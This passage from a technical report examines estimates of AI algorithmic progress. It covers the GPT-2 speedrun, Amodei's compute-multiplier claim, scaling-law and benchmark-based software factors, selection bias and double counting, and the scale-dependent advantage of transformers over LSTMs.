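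METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reviewed the speedrun's history. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up in 22 months. That is 6.5x a year, far above any software factor discussed so far.

Most of the speed-up came from catching up with existing research. METR sorted the records by where each idea came from. Techniques imported directly from existing papers and libraries gave 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6x. The first 20 records were nearly all imports and adaptations. The contributors started with something close to a 2019 design and added years of other people's research in a few months. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* therefore treats the whole gain as progress since 2019 and gets 1.61x a year. The two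 estimates, 6.5x and 1.61x, come from almost the same speed-up and differ mainly in how many years of research an analyst thinks it represents.

The speedrun doesn't fit well with Byrnes's split. It keeps the data fixed, and the post estimates that almost all of the speed-up came from using fewer FLOP, with only about 1.1x from everything else. That implies about 28x from learning algorithms, where Byrnes has 5x. His number may be too low, but the speedrun probably also overstates the gain from algorithms, because contributors tune their code for one target on one machine. The post compares the speedrun with its author's earlier experiments, which predicted a gain of 2.85x between 2019 and 2023, whereas the speedrun's rate implies 6.77x. The post suggests that some speedrun tricks may not carry over to larger models, and that the experiments may also have missed some innovations.

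Byrnes's 8x for data may be too high, if "data" means the quality of the text. According to the post, Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2 needed a tenth as much training text as the original, but the original went over its text many times, which is inefficient. The post guesses that better text alone was worth 2x to 4x. The rest came from how the developer used the text. Counting that part as data or as algorithms is a matter of taste and doesn't change the total.

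In the post, the gains are similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger for the smaller model. The concept of effective compute requires gains to be the same at every scale, and within this range that looks about right. Muon, an optimiser invented in the speedrun, has also been used to train large models such as Kimi K2. However, METR warns that training a model of 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one of more than 100 billion.

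### Counting the same engineering twice

METR also cites estimates by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach of the total improvement since the original GPT-2. Both put the improvement in FLOP efficiency at 1.6x to 1.7x a year, or roughly 33-fold over seven years. But Whitfill's total is a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, while Gundlach's is a 75-fold cut in cost. Dividing each total by 33 leaves a gain from running operations faster of about 21x for Whitfill and 2.3x for Gundlach. Whitfill's figure includes gains from bf16, a 16-bit number format, and from FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one step of the calculation.

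A number format depends on both hardware and software, since the chip has to support it and someone has to get training to work in it. Gains of this kind are easy to count twice, as both hardware and software progress. Byrnes gives two examples of how this might happen at a company like Anthropic.

Suppose the company runs its chips at 60% utilisation. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the code and get it back to 60%. They can fairly say that they made training 1.5 times more efficient. If the company had doubled its chips, the full account would be

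2 (chips) × 40/60 (loss) × 60/40 (repair) = 2

Useful computation has doubled, but an outsider who sees twice the chips and hears about a 1.5x efficiency gain will estimate a 3x increase, because nobody announced the loss that cancels out that gain.

In Byrnes's other example, the company buys a new chip that is fast at lower-precision arithmetic. Numbers with fewer bits take less work to process, but they can spoil the training, so staff have to adapt the method. Suppose the result is a 1.3x saving. If the hardware statistics already include the chip's higher low-precision speed, they already include this saving, and counting it again as a software gain gives 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69x.

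nanochat's second leaderboard entry, which switched to 8-bit arithmetic along with other changes, cut training time from 3.04 to 2.91 hours. Whether the gain from 8-bit arithmetic counts as hardware or software depends on how the source of the hardware figure measured speed, so a forecaster has to check. A price series that counts only 16-bit operations misses the gain, which then belongs under software. The same is true of a series in bit-operations, where an 8-bit operation counts for half of a 16-bit one.

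Improved utilisation can properly be credited with only a limited gain. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected published utilisation figures for large training runs, including 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022, 55% for MegaScale in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The highest is less than twice the lowest. A forecaster who counts the growth of clusters has already counted most of the work that kept utilisation from falling as they grew.

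### Amodei's fourfold estimate

Byrnes wrote those examples to explain a number from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei's 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* describes progress in terms of "compute multipliers". With a 2x multiplier, a company gets a result for $5 million that used to cost $10 million, or a better one for $50 million instead of $100 million. The multiplier is the same at both budgets, as effective compute requires. Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally a very large one of about 10x.

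A 2020 paper from Amodei's team, evidently Hernandez and Brown's, estimated algorithmic gains at about 1.68x a year. Amodei thinks the pace has probably sped up a lot since then, and says the old figure left out efficiency and hardware. He guesses the current rate is "maybe ~4x/year".

Byrnes finds this very hard to believe. Amodei has worked on these models for at least seven years, and 4x a year for seven years is about 16,000x. Byrnes estimates that learning algorithms have improved by 10x at most since 2018, not counting the adoption of the transformer and one later correction to how developers balanced model size against data. Optimisations can't make up the difference, since utilisation can't exceed 100% and numbers need at least one bit. He concludes that Amodei is probably counting some gains twice. He also says that he has no experience of training language models and that Amodei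 knows far more about it.

Readers replied that Amodei was talking about the rate today, not since 2018. Byrnes changed his wording but conceded little. He allowed that the rate may have been a little lower in the past, but said he would be surprised if it were far higher today than in 2020, when there were presumably more easy improvements left to find. He added that three 10x multipliers would already make 1,000x, and he still read Amodei as claiming at least 3,000x over seven years. One reader answered that companies now have far more researchers, which could outweigh the greater difficulty of finding improvements. Another thought the cost of matching an existing model really was falling much faster than it used to.

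Other readers argued about what the 4x covers. Some assumed that it includes better data, and pointed out that a filtering algorithm produced FineWeb-Edu. Byrnes doesn't think Amodei's wording supports that reading. The commenter with the utilisation figures said that the experiments behind Byrnes's low estimate tested only a handful of techniques, whereas the field has produced more than 40, and that Muon alone gives about 2x.

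The wording of Amodei's essay suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gap. He says that new generations of hardware have "the same effect" as better methods, and he later uses the 4x as the yearly fall in the cost of training. On that reading, the 4x already includes hardware gains. With price-performance growing 1.35x to 1.49x a year, that leaves roughly 2.7x to 3x for software, which is about what Epoch AI estimates. This doesn't fully answer Byrnes, since even 2.7x a year compounds to more than 1,000x over seven years. But a forecast that multiplied Amodei's 4x by growth in price-performance would count hardware twice, and at 1.35x a year it would be 4.5 times too high after five years.

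### What the falling price leaves out

A fixed-target rate measures how quickly an old result gets cheaper. Training GPT-2 for $73 instead of $43,000 is a 600x drop in cost, but the model is no more capable, and the drop doesn't measure how good the best model of 2026 is. Amodei argues that companies don't pocket the savings from a better method, because a smarter model is worth so much to them that they spend all the savings on training one, and usually add more. So the price of the old model and the capability of the best models can change at quite different rates.

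Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by the 25-fold gain in the efficiency of training to AlexNet's standard. Unlike 44 × 11, this product isn't an identity, because the 25x comes from a fairly small image classifier and is applied to vastly larger runs on other tasks. They called this the most speculative part of their paper and wrote only that the two trends are "somehow multiplicative".

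If anything, they thought 25x was too low. In machine translation they measured a 61-fold gain in three years. Measuring against a fixed target also misses the biggest gains, because tracking starts only once somebody has reached the target. AlexNet was itself a big advance over earlier methods, but nobody had trained an earlier system to that accuracy, so there is no earlier compute figure to compare it with. They also give the example of Go, where they guess that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. That estimate depends on guessing how DQN would have behaved at a size nobody ever tried.

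## Estimating the software factor for frontier language models

Retraining GPT-2 shows how much cheaper it has become to reproduce an old result, but forecasting the frontier requires the software gain for the largest models. Measuring that gain directly would mean training a 2026-sized model with 2019 methods, which nobody is going to do. Researchers instead infer it from existing models, which differ in size, data, method and score all at once. They estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and attribute the rest to software.

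### A scaling law with a time trend

The best-known estimate, about 3x a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They start from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other two terms are the errors from a finite model and finite data, and the exponents α and β set how fast those errors shrink.

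Better software enters the equation as if the model and its data had grown. Effective parameters and effective data increase exponentially with time t, in years, even if N and D stay fixed. That adds a shrinking factor to each error term:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−r·t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−s·t)

Here r and s are the yearly rates at which better software shrinks the two errors. Dividing each rate by its exponent converts it into growth in resources, so effective parameters grow at rate r/α and effective data at rate s/β. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at rate r/α + s/β.

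Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models and could use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. Each had a published score on at least one of three standard text collections (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). They compared about 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. They chose a version that drops E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data, and has separate values of A and B for each text collection.

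In that version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 6.1 months, a gain of 3.9x a year. Pooling the estimates from different versions gives a halving time of 7.5 months, or 3.0x a year, with an interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. That interval corresponds to gains from more than 100x a year down to 1.45x, though Ho and colleagues doubt the 100x figure.

The central rate compounds to a software gain of about 22,000x from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000x figure a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000x, though they note that early researchers rarely used enough compute for a gain that large to appear. The largest single improvement they identify is the transformer, which gives a 9.6x gain at today's scale, or nearly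 two years of progress.

Their test of different equations also leaves open whether software and compute multiply. Three of the equations let the exponents change over time, which would make the gain from new software depend on the size of the training run. The 3x figure assumes that the gain is the same for runs of every size, but those three equations predicted the held-out data about as well as the chosen one.

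### A residual, as in economics

Economists measure productivity in a similar way. In the 1950s Robert Solow worked out how much of the growth in a country's output came from more capital and more labour, and attributed the rest to technical progress. If output grows 3% and the two inputs account for 2 percentage points of that, the remaining 1 point is the Solow residual. The residual includes everything the economist failed to measure, as well as errors in measuring the inputs. The software factor has the same weakness, because if developers used more compute than the records show, the missing compute gets counted as better software.

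The AI version is less reliable than Solow's for two reasons. Solow could take the weights for capital and labour from their shares of national income, but Ho and colleagues have to estimate their exponents from the same models whose progress they want to explain. They also have to convert the software factor into units of compute, whereas Solow left his residual in units of output. The conversion divides by an exponent, so a small exponent produces a large software factor.

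Parker Whitfill's criticism in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) concerns that exponent. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Whitfill points out that software quality differs between developers, and that they choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

The resulting bias can go either way. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the methods' effect to data, and its estimate of the software factor is too low. But a developer with much better methods might outperform its competitors with a modest dataset and see no reason to collect more. The equation then underestimates the effect of data, and its estimate of the software factor is too high.

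Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. With true progress set at 1.57x a year, the method gave 1.18x in the first case and 2.5x in the second. The exact numbers depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

To estimate the size of the bias, he compares two values of β. Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the method fixed give about 0.37, and the 2024 study gives about 0.04. At 0.04, tripling the data reduces the data error by only 4%, so a year of progress that reduces it by 4% counts as a threefold gain. At 0.37, tripling the data reduces the error by a third, so the same year of progress counts as only a 1.13x gain. The growth rate falls by a factor of nine, and software would have improved about 3x from 2014 to 2023 instead of 22,000x.

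Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values could differ for many other reasons. In his summary of the note, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, he describes the argument as weak evidence. The 2024 study attributes its low exponent to the scale of the models in its dataset. Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, reviewed the question for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

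The full ninefold correction is probably too large. METR cites Whitfill's own estimate of the saving in FLOP since the original GPT-2, which doesn't depend on fitting exponents to a mixed set of models. That estimate is 1.6x to 1.7x a year, still far below 3x.

### Later estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid some of this trouble by estimating the return to compute separately. They first put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. A benchmark too easy for one pair of models still helps to rank others, and overlaps between benchmarks connect the whole set. They then assume that

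capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they look only within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. Three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rises by 0.297 a year, so the yearly software factor is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

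That estimate is only as reliable as k, which differs across the three model families. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. The gap is so large because k enters the calculation twice. When k is low, less of the improvement is attributed to compute and more to software, and the software share is then divided by that low k. The study found no reason for the low k of Llama 3.1. Taken literally, it would mean that newer models gain less from extra compute, so the curve of capability against compute has become flatter as well as moving left. But each family has only four models, so the low value could easily be noise.

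*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) separately tests whether curves for different methods are parallel. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. Within Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the slopes are similar in both families, as an even shift would produce. But both families are transformers released in 2024, the lines level off somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. They estimate the software factor at about 3.5x a year.

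The fastest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The paper fits trend lines directly to the data instead of using the statistical model. For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark index, it draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16x a year on the median line and about 60x a year on a weighted average of the lines.

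Ho's own best guess in his 2026 review is 10x a year, including post-training. He adds that it might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Method | Software factor per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a time trend, pre-training only | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon against compute | 3.5x | 2x to 40x (95%, as listed in Ho's review) |
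| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | Capability scale, with k from Llama families | 6x | 1x to 50x across families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, models with the best software | The same | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| MIRI, 2025, catch-up | Lines through the models that used least compute | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x (80%, around an overall guess of 20x) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement after reviewing the others | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

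These six measurements share authors and much of the same data, and most use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so they are not independent. A systematic error in those estimates would affect several rows at once.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's figure is higher partly because it measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Progress at the frontier is the amount by which better software raises the effective compute of the largest runs, so forecasters need this rate when they multiply software gains by growth in training compute. The catch-up rate is the one a government needs to estimate how soon a small company could copy today's best model.

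Followers have advantages that leaders don't. They know the result is possible, can often read how somebody else did it, and can train on the leader's output.

That last advantage is distillation, whose apparent gain leaves out the compute used to train the large model. If a leader uses 10^26 FLOP and a follower matches the result with 3 × 10^24, the follower uses 33 times less compute, but a leader that had to produce both models would see no reduction. Distillation therefore belongs in a catch-up rate but mostly not in a frontier rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for this reason, although developers don't always disclose which models are distilled.

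Distillation may also explain some apparent agreement between sources. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's 3x, Amodei's 4x and another 3x from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, and remarks on how close they are. But Gundlach's figure comes from the falling price of running models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests that distillation is the main reason for it, since small models that are cheap to run improve as the larger models whose output they are trained on improve. In that case the figure is weak evidence of the compute needed to train a frontier model.

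A critic of Scher's analysis argued that it depended heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers, in the critic's view, had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. If the first model to reach a score uses far more compute than it needs, the next efficient model makes progress look very fast, even if nobody has invented a better method. When Scher reran the analysis without both models, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x. The critic accepted that the two models did not explain the result, but still thought the method unreliable because the rates for individual scores varied so widely.

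The estimates are far apart. At one score, the required compute appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the required compute would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. More likely, OpenAI already had better methods than xAI, and the calculation treats a difference between two companies as a change over time. Whitfill's objection therefore also applies to a method that uses no scaling law.

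Such cases don't affect the median much, but it is still a median of catch-up rates, so a forecast of the frontier should use a lower figure. It is hard to say how much lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the models with the best software for their date improve 9x a year and the most capable models 6x, which suggests a modest gap, but that study had already removed the distilled models.

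### Post-training and data

The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It omits reasoning training, in which a model practises working through problems at length before answering. Ho's review cites one estimate that early reasoning models gained about 10x in efficiency on difficult science and mathematics questions, and another that puts the gains from individual post-training techniques at 5x to 30x. The only yearly rate he finds is Anthropic's informal 3x, which the company published without explaining its basis.

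Multiplying 3x for pre-training by 3x for post-training gives 9x, which is close to Ho's best guess, though he doesn't say he got his guess this way. Multiplying the 2025 estimates by a post-training factor would count some post-training gains twice, because those estimates use the scores of finished models and so already include some of these gains.

Those scores reflect post-training, but the compute figures mostly don't, because developers publish so little about it. As companies put more compute into post-training, capability rises without raising recorded compute, so the gain is counted as software progress. Test-time compute, used to produce longer answers, has the same effect.

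Reasoning models may explain why recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. The best description was a separate trend for reasoning models, two to three times steeper than the trend for other models, plus a one-off jump. Those three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

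Progress on the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. With k at 0.168, the earlier rate is equivalent to effective compute growing 8.1x a year, and the later rate to 60x. If training compute grew 4.5x a year throughout, the software factor rose from 1.8x a year to 13x. This calculation is rough, and the 13x includes any gain from longer answers, but it shows that 3x for the years up to 2023 and 10x for the years since could both be about right.

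A large share of the gain may come from data. Ho finds it hard to believe that new network designs and training rules alone improve efficiency 10x a year, and he takes up the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that better data explains most of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to synthetic data written by other models, often for the tasks on which developers want good results. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

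The 2024 study partly supports this, since nearly all the software progress in its fitted model comes from better use of data rather than parameters. Ho calls this weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the split. The equation also doesn't separate better text from better use of the same text. The commenter on distillation adds that the two can depend on each other, since collections of problems with checkable answers were useless for training until someone invented a method for learning from them.

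The distinction between data and algorithms matters for a forecast because a better training rule is free to reuse, while developers have to pay for new data for each new task. Part of the software factor is therefore another kind of spending, which the compute figures leave out. Data aimed at benchmarks can also raise scores more than it raises usefulness. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks.

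### Whether yearly gains add up over many years

Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI forecasts, objects to compounding the software factor at all. Suppose a farm grows ten times more apples one year, ten times more oranges the next and ten times more pears the third. Its total fruit harvest hasn't grown a thousandfold. He thinks much software progress is like this. A way of filtering text may help this year's models but be useless for larger ones that have to be trained on all the available text, and a set of practice problems may raise scores on a benchmark that nobody uses two years later.

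In terms of targets, three yearly measurements give

(gain on target 1 in year 1) × (gain on target 2 in year 2) × (gain on target 3 in year 3)

and a forecaster needs the gain on target 3 over all three years. The two are equal only if the earlier improvements still help with the later target by the same factor. Cheaper hardware meets this condition far more easily, because a chip that performs twice as many operations per dollar does so for almost any model.

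Nesov accepts that some improvements last, but thinks they are small. He points to a comparison in which six years of changes to the transformer, excluding the larger redesigns, add up to about 5x, or 1.3x a year. Others reply that most well-known improvements have kept working as models grew, including the transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data.

Ho's review offers a good test of this in its comparison of GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, at the end of 2024. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts this because the two models are fairly similar in design. Both are transformers that predict the next token, although DeepSeek-V3 uses only part of its network for each token and handles attention and word positions differently.

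Karpathy's nanochat project matched GPT-2's ability about seven years later for 1/600 of the cost. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, roughly 100x remains for algorithms, code and data together, which is 1.9x a year and far short of the million-fold gain. Growth of 3x a year would have produced about 2,200x over seven years, and growth of 10x a year, ten million.

The nanochat result doesn't rule out a larger gain at DeepSeek-V3's level. GPT-2's methods might need an absurd amount of compute to get there, if they could do it at all, and Ho thinks gains that grow with the size of the run explain part of the fast estimates. But the million-fold gain would then apply only to one high target, at a size where nobody has run the old method. Nesov's warning holds up well on the one long comparison that anyone has run. A rate of 10x may fairly describe one recent year, but using it for five years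 assumes that each year's improvements carry over in full to the next year's models, and the evidence for that is poor.

### The range of the product

Training compute grows about 4.5x a year, within Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x. The table multiplies 4.5x by four values for the software factor: Ho's best guess, the two ends of his interval, and the older estimate of 3x.

| Software factor | Effective compute per year | Software's share on the log scale | Growth over five years |
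|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 9x | 32% | 59,000-fold |
| 3x | 13.5x | 42% | 450,000-fold |
| 10x | 45x | 60% | 185 million-fold |
| 50x | 225x | 72% | 580 billion-fold |

The familiar tenfold rate is near the low end of the range. The five-year totals in the first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly ten million, whereas the uncertainty in training compute changes the total by a factor of less than eight. Whitfill's correction would put the total lower still, at about 5x a year. The 50x row is hard to believe over five years, since long comparisons give little support even to 10x, but the interval for a single year is about as wide as the table shows.

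The uncertainty about capability is much smaller than the table suggests, because a high software factor usually goes with a low return to compute, k. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the most capable models improve by 0.55 units a year. That is equivalent to 16x more effective compute a year using the k of Llama 2, or nearly 100x using the k of Llama 3.1. Because both figures describe the same improvement, a forecaster who simply extends the trend gets the same capability from either.

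For the same reason, mixing sources is risky. If a forecaster takes a software factor from a study with a low k and then uses a higher k to convert effective compute into capability, they will predict far too much progress.

The split between the factors matters once one of them changes. If training compute stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at 47% of its former pace using the Llama 2 figures, where software supplies 0.26 of the 0.55 units. Using the Llama 3.1 figures, where software supplies 0.40, it would continue at 73%. These estimates differ substantially, but by far less than a factor of ten million.

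Algorithmic progress might slow, however, if compute grows more slowly. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, better algorithms come from experiments, and the supply of compute for experiments limits how quickly researchers find them. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, regardless of whether compute or algorithms contributed more to past growth. They assume this relationship and don't test it directly, and it excludes the possibility that more or better researchers could make up for the missing compute.

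## Recurrent networks against transformers: a gain that grows with scale

Compute may also affect the software factor more directly than by enabling experiments. If a new method's advantage grows with the size of the training run, the measured software gain rises whenever developers use larger training runs, even if nobody improves the method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new language models at a range of sizes, instead of inferring the gains from published results.

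### Training both kinds of network

The older method is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a leading design for language models before 2017. It is a recurrent network, so it processes text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step. Anything it needs from the start of a paragraph has to stay in that memory until the end. The transformer, introduced in 2017, replaces this memory with attention, a mechanism that compares each token directly with all the earlier tokens in the passage.

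Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on web text. These models are tiny compared with even the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. A badly tuned LSTM would have exaggerated the transformer's advantage, so they tuned both families equally and improved the LSTM where they could. They found that an LSTM with one layer worked better than one with two. Turning off dropout, which disables random parts of a network to stop it memorising a small dataset, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

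They then compared the compute each network needed to reach the same loss. According to Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Those figures come from the paper's first version. The revised version, which includes larger LSTMs, gives 7.9 times and 29 times at the same two levels of loss. In both versions, a thirtyfold increase in compute roughly quadrupled the transformer's advantage.

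The gains from the other changes they tested did not grow with scale. They built a "Retro Transformer" by returning several components of a modern transformer to their 2017 versions, and its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one's. Changing the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, also gave about the same gain at every size. Many improvements apparently shift the curve evenly, as the GPT-2 replications also suggested, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers made it steeper as well.

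### How a steeper curve looks like continuing progress

Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their figure for the part that no amount of compute can remove. The remainder, called the reducible loss, falls roughly as a power of compute, C. If it is aC^(−p) for the old method and bC^(−q) for the new one, with q larger than p, then extra compute helps the new method more.

A developer trains the new method with compute C. To match the result, the old method would need an amount of compute C_old that satisfies

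a × C_old^(−p) = b × C^(−q)

Solving for C_old gives the run's effective compute, with the old method as the reference:

C_old = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p)

Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, C drops out of the last line and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows with compute.

The paper's first version reports an exponent q of 0.094 for the transformer. An LSTM exponent p of about 0.066 reproduces the rise in the gain from 6.3x to 26x. With these values, ten times more compute removes 19% of the transformer's reducible loss and 14% of the LSTM's. The ratio q/p is 1.42, so the gain grows as C^0.42 and effective compute as C^1.42.

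Suppose that for six years training compute grows 4.1x a year, the rate the paper uses for notable models, while everybody trains the same transformer with no improvements.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.1x | 4,750-fold |
| Gain over the LSTM | 1.8x | 35-fold |
| Effective compute, with the LSTM as reference | 7.4x | 166,000-fold |

An analyst who used the LSTM as the reference would record a software factor of 1.8x a year, even though nobody had invented anything. That factor would fall to 1.3x if compute growth slowed to 2x a year, and to 1.0x if compute stopped growing.

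Steven Byrnes makes the same point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He imagines that everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then only makes them bigger. By 2025 their lead over the LSTM is ten times as large as in 2018, and the usual statistical method would count that increase as new algorithmic progress.

This problem arises in estimates that track frontier models, where each model is larger than the last. Retraining to a fixed target avoids it by comparing every method at the same level of performance.

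Taken literally, the formula also puts the LSTM ahead of the transformer below about 10^13 FLOP. This crossing point may not be real, because it is at the bottom edge of the experiments, but it illustrates how a researcher who can only do small runs may reject a method that would win at scale. The opposite mistake is also possible. Ho's review for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Developers therefore need compute to find out which methods work at scale.

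### Improvements that overlap

The factors can also interact within software. To measure individual improvements, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model and leave the rest unchanged. They started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and asked how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3 when they replaced one component with an older or simpler version.

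| Newer component | Gain measured alone |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05x |

They also reverted several components at once. Four changes made since 2017 (to rescaling, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule) would have given 3.55x if their separate gains multiplied, but together they gave 1.33x. With the switch from the LSTM included, the separate gains multiply to 21.7x, but the measured total was 7.9x.

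Nearly all of that shortfall comes from the four later changes. For the move from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, the predicted gain of 6.1x (21.7 / 3.55) is close to the measured gain of 5.9x (7.9 / 1.33).

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation based on cars. A modern car fitted with a Model T engine may run worse than a Model T, because its other parts don't suit the engine. Measuring the modern engine's value by this swap would overstate it, and the same would be true of every other part. In AI, for example, the optimiser Adam helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers, so the gain from Adam depends on the network it trains.

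The overlap is probably real, but its size depends on the method of comparison. The figures of 1.33x and 7.9x come from lines fitted across many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7x for the four changes and 5.9x for the whole set.

This result matters most for forecasters who calculate a software factor from a list of inventions. They could multiply Amodei's compute multipliers of 1.2x, 2x and 10x into a yearly total only if his company measured each one with the others in place. An estimate based on finished models, like Epoch AI's 3x, already accounts for overlap between the gains, because each model contains all its components.

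### Chinchilla and the 3,360x total

The second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised increasing the amount of text more slowly than the size of the model as compute grew. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go to a model ten times larger trained on ten times as much text. People call this Chinchilla scaling, after a model trained that way. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 study.

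Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute the older advice requires, assuming the newer advice is correct. The two give similar results at the sizes that Kaplan's team tested and diverge at larger ones. The gain from switching stays below tenfold for much of the range of modern training runs. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake made little difference until runs became very large, and finding it required an expensive series of large runs.

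Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 2023 to see how much of the historical record these changes could explain. On their trend for notable models, a run that year used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, far less than the largest runs. They estimate a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM. The last gain and the logarithmic shares in the table are derived from their figures.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 scale | Share on the log scale |
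|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, trained on Kaplan's recipe | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together make up 88% of the total on the log scale. "Everything else" is mainly mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a 2x gain, based on other studies. The four later changes together account for the remaining 1.3x.

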